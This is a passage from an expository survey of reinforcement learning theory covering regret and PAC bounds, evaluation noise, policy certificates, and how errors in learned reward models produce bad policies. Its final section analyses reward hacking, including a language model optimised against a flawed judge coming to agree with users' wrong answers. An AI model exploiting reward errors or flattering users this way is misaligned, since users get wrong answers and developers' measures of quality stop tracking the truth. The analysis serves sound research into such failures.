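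The minimax rate describes the hardest task, and many tasks are easier. Zhang and colleagues also proved a bound that depends on how much outcomes vary. If the environment is nearly deterministic, the part of the regret that grows with √K almost vanishes, leaving a term of order SAH², or about 16,000 in the example.

In other tasks, the states resemble one another, so experience in one state provides information about others. The tabular formula would require impractically many episodes for backgammon, which has 10²⁰ states. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys results that replace the number of states with a measure of the task's structure. For example, if the rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, about d³H⁴/ε² episodes are enough, however many states there are. Steier warns against applying this bound to the features of an arbitrary neural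 network, because they may not satisfy the linearity assumption.

### How uniform-PAC links accuracy and regret

A PAC guarantee with a single ε allows an algorithm to stop learning once it finds a policy within ε of the best, so the remaining gap can last forever. A regret bound can allow an unlimited number of bad episodes, because regret may keep growing slowly.

Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) proved in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that no algorithm can have both expected regret that grows more slowly than T and a finite PAC bound for small ε on every two-armed bandit. Suppose arm A has a mean reward of 0.6 and arm B has a mean reward of 0.5, and the algorithm stops trying B after some finite number of tries. If B's mean were 0.7 instead, those tries could, with some small probability, have given equally low rewards. The algorithm would then never return to B and would lose an average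 of 0.1 in every later round. To keep its expected regret growing more slowly than T, it must therefore keep trying B forever.

Their alternative, uniform-PAC, requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes with a gap above ε stays below a bound that grows only as a power of 1/ε, for every ε at once. An algorithm with this property converges to optimal policies, except with probability δ. It avoids the impossibility result because it is allowed to fail with probability δ, whereas that result concerns regret averaged over all outcomes.

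Uniform-PAC also limits regret. Suppose that for every ε, at most C/ε² episodes have a gap above ε. Sort the first T episodes from the largest gap to the smallest. The kth largest gap can't exceed √(C/k), because otherwise too many episodes would lie above that level. The regret is therefore at most

√C × (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√T) ≤ 2√(CT).

If C is of order SAH³, this matches the minimax regret. A guarantee for only one ε gives a weaker result. The bad episodes can add regret proportional to 1/ε², and the others can add up to ε each, or εT in total. Even the best choice of ε gives regret of order T^(2/3). For a million episodes, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000.

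UCB1 does not achieve uniform-PAC because its bonus contains ln t, which grows without limit and makes the learner return to every action infinitely often. The algorithm of Dann and colleagues achieves it with a bonus that depends on n, the number of times the action has been tried, and shrinks at a rate of about √(ln ln n / n). Policy certificates are meant to identify bad episodes as they happen, which none of these guarantees does.

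### One reward at the end of a long task

Part of the growth with H comes from the scale of the rewards. If each step can give a reward of up to 1, a longer task has a larger possible return, so a fixed ε is a stricter requirement. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recommends capping the total reward per episode at 1 instead, which makes long and short tasks comparable and suits tasks with few rewards.

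Wang, Du and Yang (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that the number of episodes then needs to grow only with the logarithm of the horizon H for tasks with a manageable number of states and the same dynamics at every step. An algorithm can learn from failed episodes in these tasks because every transition improves its estimate of the dynamics. When the dynamics change from step to step, the agent still has to find the right step at which to act, and the number of episodes needed still includes a factor of H.

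Comparing two given policies also takes no more episodes in a long task. If one succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%, the gap equals two standard errors after 196 episodes of each, whether an episode lasts 5 steps or 5,000.

The problem is much harder for a policy gradient method that learns only from the final reward. Suppose a task has n stages, the agent completes each with probability 0.9, and it earns a reward only if it completes them all. About one run in 3 succeeds with 10 stages, one in 194 with 50, and one in 38,000 with 100. On the longer tasks, nearly every run earns 0, even when the agent completes almost every stage.

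In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) analysed tasks of this kind, in which the agent completes each of n stages with probability p. They proved that the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient falls as p^(n/2). Averaging over N runs reduces noise only by a factor of √N, so the number of runs needed grows as 1/pⁿ. The minimax results are consistent with this exponential growth because they concern the best possible algorithm for a table of states.

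### Effective horizon length

A well-known forecast of AI progress also relies on an important assumption about how much computation delayed rewards add to training. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy. It used the human brain as a guide to the model's size, and multiplied the computation per second of experience by the number of training samples and the "effective horizon length".

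Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* defines the effective horizon length as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system improves or worsens its performance. In the two-option example, it takes 392 rounds to tell, at two standard errors, whether switching from B to A is an improvement. A longer delay before the reward, rarer rewards and more noise all increase the effective horizon. Cotra's report measures the horizon in subjective seconds, roughly the time a person would need to process the same data.

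If a sample takes one year instead of one second, the forecast's estimated computation rises by a factor of about 30 million. Cotra therefore used separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested whether the cost really grows in proportion to the horizon. Their agent labelled images of handwritten digits and received an immediate reward of 1 for each correct label. The next image did not depend on the agent's answer. The researchers made the task artificially "long" by having the algorithm credit each reward to all the earlier actions as well, with a discount factor of

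γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1),

where h is the horizon. With h = 1, γ is 0 and each action gets credit only for its own reward. With a longer horizon, each action also gets credit for later rewards that it did not affect. The reward k steps later has a weight of γᵏ, so it adds variance in proportion to γ²ᵏ. Adding these up gives

γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + … = γ²/(1 − γ²) = (h + 1/h − 2)/4.

For long horizons, this grows in proportion to h. But the gradient also has variance that does not depend on h, from the action's own reward and the choice of images. The number of samples needed should therefore be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to h.

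The researchers varied the horizon h from 1 to 256 and counted the samples needed to reach 99% accuracy. The results closely followed this pattern, though less closely for short horizons and large models. If the fixed part were 900 samples and each unit of h added 100, doubling the horizon from 1 to 2 would raise the number of samples needed by only 10%, while doubling it from 100 to 200 would raise it by 92%.

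A multiplier proportional to the horizon would therefore overstate how much extra training is needed when a short task is lengthened. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how long a realistic task must be before the fixed part becomes negligible. The experiment also left out the main difficulties of long tasks. Every action immediately received an informative reward, and the agent never had to explore or complete a sequence of steps before receiving one. When rewards are rare, the true multiplier could be higher than Cotra's reasoning suggests. The paper also found that a model of the same size needed about 2,000 times as much training to be compute-efficient on the video game Dota 2 as on the digits with h = 1.

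### What training on long tasks has shown since

Experiments with language models in 2025 and 2026 show the drawbacks of a single late reward and several ways to reduce them. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) joined simple school mathematics problems into chains, with each answer supplying a number for the next problem. They rewarded a model with about 3 billion parameters only when its final answer was correct. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent on chains of different lengths.

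| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 4 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Only chains of five | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Chains of one, then two, up to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

Training on the longest chains alone did not help the model solve them, even with as much computation as the gradual curriculum. The curriculum worked better because each stage began with tasks that the model could already sometimes solve. Under a simplified model of learning, Motwani and colleagues proved that training directly on long chains requires a batch size that grows exponentially with length, while a curriculum needs only polynomially many samples. The proof assumes that each depth has a separate skill to learn. The untrained model solved 35% of the two-problem chains but would have solved 69% if the errors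 had been independent, so longer chains did require something beyond accuracy on single problems.

Another approach is to reward partial progress. Fu and colleagues give the model credit for reaching each intermediate result in a reference solution. The model gets full credit for reaching the final answer, even if it took another route. They tested this on synthetic mathematics problems whose difficulty depends on the number of linked steps, n. The table gives the success rates in percent after the same amount of training.

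| Reward | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Final answer only | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Partial credit for the whole response | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Partial credit for each segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

The final answer was a good enough signal on the shortest problems but provided almost no signal on the longer ones, where assigning credit to the right segment became important.

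However, partial credit can change the objective. Fu and colleagues prove that their reward has the same optimal policies as rewarding only the final answer if some policy can solve the task every time. Without that condition, the optimal policies can differ. Suppose one policy solves a problem half the time and otherwise makes no progress, while another always reaches 60% of the intermediate results but never solves the problem. The second policy earns more partial credit on average, 0.6 compared with 0.5.

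Agents that act in simulated environments also benefit from intermediate rewards. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) divided each run at milestones and judged each action partly by progress within its segment, in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*. Their agent succeeded on 92.9% of long household tasks, compared with 53.5% for GRPO, and the share of samples that contributed to learning rose from 23.7% to 82.0%. *T1* (2026) describes a 122-billion-parameter model that learned to operate a computer terminal in tasks of more than 300 turns. Its grader checks several conditions separately, so the reward is more detailed than a single pass or fail.

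The amount of training needed for longer reasoning need not grow exponentially. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) measured the number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy on artificial logic problems. Over the range tested, the number of steps grew as a power of the depth of the proof, with an exponent between 1.05 and 2.60, so doubling the depth multiplied the steps by between 2.1 and 6.1. The exponent was higher for problems that used a richer logic. A carefully designed curriculum made training more efficient.

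Giving an agent more steps than it can use wastes computation. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that the success rate of tool-using agents rose with the maximum number of steps and then levelled off, while computation kept increasing. Their method sets the limit slightly above the length of 90% of recent successful runs. On one benchmark, this saved up to 25% of the tokens per training step, and the agents performed better than those trained with fixed or steadily increasing limits.

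Developers can also avoid waiting for the final reward. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents on predictions of the final reward made from the early part of each run. Their method scored 1.9 percentage points higher than training on full runs and used 52.7% fewer tokens. Each sample takes less compute this way, but extra runs cannot remove any systematic error in the predictions.

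## Can anyone tell how far a policy is from optimal?

Bounds on sample size describe what a good algorithm will achieve after enough episodes, but they do not measure the policy from a particular training run. Measuring the gap V(π*) − V(π) requires a number for each term. Running the policy enough times gives an estimate of V(π). For V(π*), the usual approach is to look for an upper bound.

### How precisely a test measures V(π)

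Suppose a policy succeeds on a fraction p of n randomly chosen tasks. The standard error of p is √(p × (1 − p)/n), and the interval within 1.96 standard errors of p contains the true success rate in about 95% of such tests. The table assumes a measured success rate of 60%. The last column gives the smallest difference that is significant at the 5% level between two policies with similar scores, tested on separate sets of tasks.

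| Tasks | Standard error | 95% interval | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 points | 50.4% to 69.6% | 13.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 57.0% to 63.0% | 4.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 59.0% to 61.0% | 1.4 points |

The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. A policy that passes all 100 tasks gets an interval of zero width, even though a policy that fails 3% of the time would also pass all 100 about one time in 20.

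*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a language model's score into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. If two models each score 50% on 100 questions, one by always solving the same half and the other by solving every question half the time, both scores have a standard error of 5 points. But the first model would get exactly the same score on the same test again, so repeating the test would reveal no noise. A curve of test scores during training also misses data noise, because every point on it uses the same questions.

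Giving both models the same questions makes a comparison more precise, since only the questions on which they differ affect the result. Suppose model A gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 570. If each model were given a separate set of questions, A's 3-point lead would be 1.4 standard errors. If both were given the same set, and A got 80 right that B got wrong while B got 50 right that A got wrong, the lead would be 2.6 standard errors. Averaging scores over several answers to each question also improves precision. For typical models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that the two steps together reduce the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

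Published rankings often ignore these errors. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such comparisons, re-analysed a public ranking of language models. A third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

### When the same training run gives a different policy

An error bar of this kind describes one finished policy. To judge the training method, one also has to know how much the result would change if the training were repeated. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the starting weights and the order of the training examples. On the same 1,000 test items, the three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Until then, the researchers had attributed differences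 smaller than this spread to better training data.

The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points. If a test on 1,000 tasks adds an independent standard error of 1.5 points, a single run's score has a total standard error of

√(4.4² + 1.5²) ≈ 4.7 points.

With 10,000 tasks the total is still 4.4, so a larger test hardly helps and more training runs are needed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that detecting a difference of 6.3 points with 90% probability would take about 11 runs of each method, and detecting a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. These runs also used supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning adds another source of variation because an agent's early luck affects which actions it tries next and therefore what data it collects.

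In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied a benchmark of 26 Atari games on which most papers had reported three or five runs. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times, then drew small sets of runs at random to see how much the median score varied. Reliable medians took 50 to 100 runs. Their results also suggested that the published scores put two of the algorithms in the wrong order. They recommended reporting confidence intervals and replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores and needs far fewer runs.

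A small set of runs can also miss occasional failures. If one training run in ten collapses, a set of five will include no collapse 59% of the time. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns against concluding from a few runs that the variance is low.

For a large model, even five runs may take too much compute. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much the score varies over the last few checkpoints (saved copies of the model) of a single run. This takes little compute, but it can't show that another seed would have led to a model 8 points worse.

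### Why the best checkpoint looks too good

Developers usually save many checkpoints during training, test them all, and keep the one with the highest score. That score is too high on average, for the same reason that the largest of several noisy value estimates is too high. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 60%, and each is tested on a separate set of 100 tasks. The highest score will be about 67.5% on average. With 1,000 tasks each, it will be about 62.4%. If all ten are tested on the same tasks, an easy or hard set raises or lowers all their scores together, so only the rest of the error inflates the highest score on average.

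Reporting the highest score has distorted comparisons between algorithms. Agarwal and colleagues found that the paper introducing the algorithm CURL reported the maximum of ten evaluations during training, while other papers reported performance at the end. When they also used the maximum for DER, an older algorithm, it scored far higher than CURL.

Repeated selection on a small test makes the inflation much worse. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), language models rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept the best version if it scored higher than the current one. When the loop reused the same 16 test items throughout, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The experiments compared prompts rather than reinforcement learning checkpoints, but the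 selection step is the same.

Hu and Tang also show that the bias can arise with a single candidate. Suppose a change makes the model worse by one standard error of the test. The measured effect is right on average across all tests, but if the developer keeps the change only when it appears to help, the measured effect in those cases is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average.

The remedy, which resembles Double Q-learning, is to choose with one set of tasks and measure with another. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 fresh items were enough to remove the average bias from the reported improvement, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

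An inflated score would matter less if the chosen checkpoint were reliably the best one, but the evidence for that is weak. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) compared several selection rules. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation reward gave the best result in 4 of 12 cases in one set of experiments and in none of 12 in another. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that more validation data improved selection but could not establish that the selected checkpoints were better than the last one.

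### Policy certificates

Testing other policies can only show that V(π*) is at least as high as the best of them. To limit how far a policy falls short of optimal, one needs an upper bound on what any policy could earn, including policies nobody has tried.

Dann and colleagues obtain such a bound from the optimism that many algorithms already use for exploration. Before each episode, their algorithm outputs a policy certificate, which is a number that the policy's optimality gap should not exceed. For a task with a small table of states, it works as follows:

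1. For every action in every state, the algorithm records the number of tries, the average reward and how often each next state followed.
2. It calculates an error margin for each action, which shrinks as the number of tries grows.
3. Working backwards from the last step, it computes an optimistic value for each action: the average reward, plus the average optimistic value of the next state, plus the margin.
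4. The policy chooses the action with the highest optimistic value in each state.
5. For the same policy, the algorithm computes a pessimistic value in the same way, but subtracts the margin.
6. The certificate is the optimistic value of the starting state minus its pessimistic value.

If the margins are wide enough, the optimistic value is at least V(π*) and the pessimistic value is at most V(π), so the difference between them is at least the gap. The algorithm sets the margins so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, these bounds hold in every episode of the run.

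Calculating the pessimistic value requires care because the algorithm chose the policy using the same data. An action may look good only because its rewards were lucky, so a standard confidence interval for a policy fixed in advance would be too optimistic. The usual remedy is to use a margin wide enough to hold for any policy. Dann and colleagues get narrower margins by starting with a bound on the action's optimal value, meaning the value of taking the action and acting optimally afterward, which does not depend on the data. They then subtract an allowance for how far the policy's later choices may fall short of optimal, based on the difference between the optimistic and pessimistic values of the next state.

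The calculation is simple for the two-armed bandit. By a standard inequality for averages of rewards between 0 and 1, a margin of 1.48/√n around each average is wide enough for both options with 95% confidence, where n is the number of tries of each, fixed in advance. (Margins that must hold in every episode are somewhat wider.) Suppose the observed averages happen to equal the true ones, 0.6 and 0.5:

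| Tries of each option | A lies between | B lies between | Certificate for "always A" (true gap 0) | Certificate for "always B" (true gap 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.452 and 0.748 | 0.352 and 0.648 | 0.296 | 0.396 |
| 1,000 | 0.553 and 0.647 | 0.453 and 0.547 | 0.094 | 0.194 |
| 10,000 | 0.585 and 0.615 | 0.485 and 0.515 | 0.030 | 0.130 |

After 100 tries of each option, the certificate for "always A" allows for a gap of almost 0.3, even though the policy is optimal. After 1,000 tries, A's whole interval lies above B's, so we can conclude that A is better. The certificate is still 0.094 because it subtracts A's lower limit from A's upper limit. Comparing the two options directly would give a tighter bound here. In a long task, comparing every pair of policies is impractical because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

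### How well certificates work

Dann and colleagues tested certificates in simulations, where they could calculate a policy's true gap from optimal. One task had 10 states, 40 actions and 5 steps, and its rewards depended on ten background features, such as a customer's details. Halfway through the 4 million episodes, previously rare kinds of customer became common, and both the gap and the certificates jumped. Over the whole run, their correlation was 0.94. This suggests an operator could use certificates to notice when a policy has stopped working well.

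In a second simulation, a bandit with 40 actions, the correlation was 0.88. The true gap exceeded 0.2 in just over 42% of the episodes with a certificate above 0.2, so an operator who intervened whenever the certificate passed 0.2 would have done so unnecessarily more than half the time. That may be acceptable if intervening means offering a customer a discount, but not if it means stopping a treatment.

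The main limitation is the amount of data required. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of episodes with a certificate above ε is at most

S × A × H²/ε² + S² × A × H³/ε.

For 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and ε = 1, the first term is 16,000 and the second is 3.2 million. The second term matters less as ε shrinks, so the method's rate is nearly the best possible for very small gaps. The bound is too large to be useful for a task with as many states as backgammon.

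Steier recommends deploying a policy only once its certificate falls below the tolerable gap. But Steier also lists guarantees for large neural networks, under conditions that users can check, as an open problem. Dann and colleagues also prove that in some tasks with background features, their own algorithm never stops issuing large certificates, though it issues them less and less often. This happens because data from one kind of customer widens the margins for another.

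Certificates can also stop improving when the learner does not control which actions it observes. *Ask to Learn* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that has a fixed set of records and can ask a collaborator, such as a computer model of a physician, to act in a simulator. The learner picks the situation, but the collaborator picks the action. If the collaborator never takes some action, further requests provide no information about it. Suppose the records contain 100 tries of Option B and the collaborator always chooses A. The estimate for A will converge on 0.60, but B could still be worth as much as 0.648, so no number of requests can certify a gap below 0.048 for "always A". Zhang and colleagues call this a certification limit. Where certification was possible, their method needed 3 to 22 times fewer requests than simpler ways of choosing the situations. Their theory also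 covers only tasks with small tables.

All of these bounds concern the observed rewards. If the grader accepted 30% of B's failures, the certificate for "always B" would shrink towards zero even though B is the worse option.

### Estimating the best value without finding the best policy

A certificate becomes small only as the learner finds a good policy. In some problems, though, the learner can estimate how well the best policy would do long before it can find that policy. *Sublinear Optimal Policy Value Estimation in Contextual Bandits* (Kong, Valiant and Brunskill, 2019) proves this for a setting in which the learner sees d features x of each case, such as a patient's measurements, and chooses one of K actions. The expected reward of action a is a weighted sum of the features, β_a · x, plus a constant.

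The reason is easiest to see with two actions, no constants, and features that are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The difference between the two expected rewards is then also normally distributed, and its standard deviation is the length of the vector β₁ − β₂. The best policy picks the larger reward in each case, which gives it an expected return of

V(π*) = 0.4 × length of (β₁ − β₂).

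To act optimally, the learner needs the direction of this vector, which means estimating all d entries. The optimal value depends only on the vector's length, a single number.

Estimating a vector's length takes less data than estimating its direction. If y is the reward in a case with features x, the product y × x equals the weight vector β on average, although a single case gives an extremely noisy estimate. For two different cases i and j, yᵢ × yⱼ × (xᵢ · xⱼ) therefore equals the squared length of β on average. Averaging this over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n cases gives a good estimate once n is of order √d. For several actions, Kong and colleagues also estimate the products β_a · β_b. They then simulate normally distributed rewards with these properties and average the largest reward from each simulation.

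Ignoring constants and logarithms, estimating V(π*) to within ε takes K√d/ε² samples, while finding a good policy takes d/ε². With 10,000 features, two actions and ε = 0.1, that is 20,000 samples instead of a million. Subtracting a measured V(π) from the estimate of V(π*) estimates how far π is from optimal. A hospital could also use the estimate of V(π*) to decide whether the available treatments are good enough to be worth optimizing.

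The result depends on the strong assumptions that the rewards are linear, the features are normally distributed, and the learner knows how the features vary together. The last assumption is the easiest to meet, because the learner can get this information from records of past patients, even if the records contain no outcomes.

*Estimating Optimal Policy Value in General Linear Contextual Bandits* (Lee, Kong and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to many other distributions of features. The method replaces the maximum over actions with a polynomial, and the learner can estimate the polynomial's average by multiplying together data from several cases. The number of samples needed still grows only as √d, but it grows exponentially in 1/ε, so the method is mainly of theoretical interest. A second, more practical algorithm uses about √d/ε² samples to estimate an upper bound on V(π*). The bound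 is exact for normally distributed features and may be too high otherwise.

The saving comes entirely from the structure that the cases share. Lee and colleagues proved that in an ordinary bandit with K unrelated options, estimating the best value takes on the order of K/ε² samples, as many as finding the best option. Any untested option might be the best one, and results from the others contain no information about it.

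### Games, planners with extra information, and perfect scores

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the game's structure can limit the gap. A natural measure of a strategy is the return it guarantees against the strongest possible opponent. The best achievable guarantee is the value of the game, and a strategy's exploitability is the amount by which its guarantee falls short of that value. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0 by symmetry. A player who chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each loses 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points per round on average to an opponent who always plays paper. No opponent can do better, so the exploitability is 0.1.

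When the value of a game is unknown, a pair of strategies, one for each player, is enough to bound it. The value to the first player is at least what the first player's strategy wins against its strongest opponent, and at most what anyone could win against the second player's strategy. If these two numbers are close, both strategies are nearly optimal. The strongest opponent is hard to find in a large game, so researchers may have to train one to look for weaknesses, and if it finds none, a better opponent still might. Exploitability measures how a strategy does against its strongest opponent, which differs from V(π) against a fixed opponent, where a risky strategy may earn more than a safe one.

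A planner with information the agent could never have also gives an upper bound. Suppose a planner sees both payouts in the two-armed bandit before choosing. It gets a reward unless both options fail, so it averages 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. No real policy can do better, so "always A" is at most 0.2 below optimal.

This bound is loose because the planner knows the random outcomes in advance. Operations researchers tighten it by subtracting a penalty for using that knowledge. The penalty must average zero for any policy that cannot see ahead, so that the average returns of real policies stay the same. In the bandit, for example, subtracting half the difference between the chosen option's payout and its mean lowers the planner's average from 0.8 to 0.69. Subtracting the full difference replaces every payout with its mean and lowers the bound to exactly 0.6.

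In a task with many steps, the ideal charge depends on V*, which is unknown, but an approximate value function also gives a valid bound, and a better approximation can give a tighter one. These methods, called dual bounds, need a simulator in which the designer can fix the random events in advance and calculate average outcomes one step ahead, so they suit inventory planning better than conversations with people.

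Some tasks have a known upper limit on the score. In the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks, no policy can score above 1,000, so a policy with an expected score of 900 is within 100 points of optimal. Agarwal and colleagues use "optimality gap" for a related but different measure, the average shortfall from a chosen target score. If the target is the score of an average human player, an agent can have an optimality gap of zero and still play far below the best possible level.

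A perfect score may also be impossible for any policy to reach. In the bandit, "Always A" is optimal even though it earns 0.6 per round and a perfect score is 1. The same is true if a task lacks information the agent needs, as when a question has two reasonable interpretations but only one accepted answer. Suppose one language model solves 60% of a set of tasks and another solves 75%. Apart from sampling error, the first model is between 15 and 40 points below the optimum. If a later model solves 90%, the range narrows to 30 to 40 points.

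## How wrong can a learned reward be before the policy suffers?

Policy certificates cannot detect mistaken rewards, which matters most when the rewards come from a model. Nobody can write a program that computes how helpful an answer is, so developers train a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's judgements to score responses. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

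### From comparisons to scores

The training data usually consist of comparisons, in which a labeller sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry formula, from 1952, converts the scores r_A and r_B of two responses into the probability that a labeller prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Two options with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

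Labellers often disagree. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every comparison were equally hard and the labellers judged independently, this rate would mean that each picked the more popular response about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports a similar rate of 72%, and found that taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Annotators judging long research reports in *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) agreed 63% of the time at first, and about 85% after discussing their differences.

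People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same response in 68% of them. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

Annotators sometimes disagree because of carelessness, but often because their tastes differ. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several labels per comparison and found that annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. Most of these cases involved style, such as length or formatting, or a prompt with more than one reasonable reading. Reward models are almost as confident on pairs that divide annotators as on pairs where they agree. One widely used model gave its favoured response an average 84% chance of winning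 where annotators agreed, and 76% where most of them had called the pair a tie.

### Why label noise becomes a fixed error

Labellers' occasional mistakes behave like the zero-mean noise described earlier, and collecting more labels reduces their effect. Once training ends, the reward model's weights are fixed, and it scores a given prompt and response the same way every time. Any error it learned from those mistakes is then systematic.

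Suppose that 60% of people prefer response A to response B. If the training data contain five labels for this pair, the majority favours B with probability 0.32. A reward model that learned from a sample where the majority favours B will score B above A in every episode. Drawing more responses from the policy makes the estimate of its average score more precise, but doesn't correct the reward model's error. Only new labels can do that, and with 101 labels the chance of a wrong majority falls to about 2%.

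Real reward models are seldom trained on the same pair of responses twice. They generalise from features that many responses share, so a few labels that mistakenly favour long answers by chance can raise the scores of long answers everywhere. More labels can't settle differences of taste either, because they only make the model's estimate of what the majority likes more precise.

Clear-cut comparisons give a stronger guarantee on the policy than close ones. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves a bound on the optimality gap of a policy trained on the learned reward. The bound shrinks as a power of the number of comparisons, and the exponent triples as preferences go from unclear to decisive.

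### Low test error, large gap

Developers usually check a reward model on held-out data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves that a low enough test error guarantees a small optimality gap, or regret. It also proves that at any fixed test error, some data distributions still allow large regret. The paper calls this second case an error–regret mismatch.

A short calculation shows both halves for a single prompt with finitely many responses. Let the test error be the average size of the mistake, |observed reward − true reward|, over the test data. The policy picks the response with the highest observed reward. It can prefer this response to the truly best one only if the mistakes on the two add up to at least the difference in their true rewards. Each mistake also counts towards the test error in proportion to how often that response occurs in the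 data. Therefore,

optimality gap ≤ test error / (probability of the rarest response in the data).

If every response makes up at least 1% of the data, a test error of 0.001 limits the gap to 0.1. But a language model can write an enormous number of responses, most with a probability close to zero, so the bound is useless there.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple example in which a reward model with a small test error leads to a bad policy. A good response has a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores it correctly. A bad response has a true reward of −1, but the model gives it a positive score, say +1. The test error is only 0.02 if the starting policy writes the bad response 1% of the time, and 0.0002 if it does so 0.01% of the time. In both cases, a policy that maximises the score always writes the bad response and has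 an optimality gap of 1.

In practice, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the responses the new policy writes. With this penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(its starting probability) × e^(β × observed reward),

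where a larger β means a weaker penalty and so more optimisation pressure.

| Pressure β | Bad responses, if 1% at the start | Bad responses, if 0.01% at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 36% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 97% | 23% |
| 12 | 99.9% | 94% |

Making the bad response rarer only delays the failure. If it is a hundred times rarer, the test error falls by a factor of 100, but raising β by 4.6 is enough to undo the protection.

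Dandapanthula and colleagues saw the same pattern with a language model that answered trivia questions after the user had endorsed a wrong answer. The model originally agreed with the user 3.1% of the time. They calculated that optimising it against a judge that rewarded agreement, with β = 4, would raise the rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's typical answers left the error above 33%, because 97% of those answers were right and so few labels covered the judge's mistakes. Using 256 labels on answers sampled to include those that optimisation might make common reduced the error to 2.1%.

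Their general bound has the same structure as the calculation above. The gap, including the penalty, is at most the product of β/2, the variance of the reward error on the labelled data, and a coverage factor. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of a response's probability under any policy that training might produce to its probability in the data.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved matching limits for a policy that draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score. Drawing more responses raises the chance of including a good one, but also the chance of including a badly misjudged one. A mistake that affects 1% of responses turns up in 10% of batches of ten and 63% of batches of a hundred. For any fixed average error, they construct cases in which the gap grows in proportion to √N. They also show that no method can avoid the problem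 entirely. If the best policy relies on a response that the starting policy produces 1% of the time, and the root-mean-square error is 0.05, for any method there is a case with a gap of at least 0.125.

### What happens as optimisation continues

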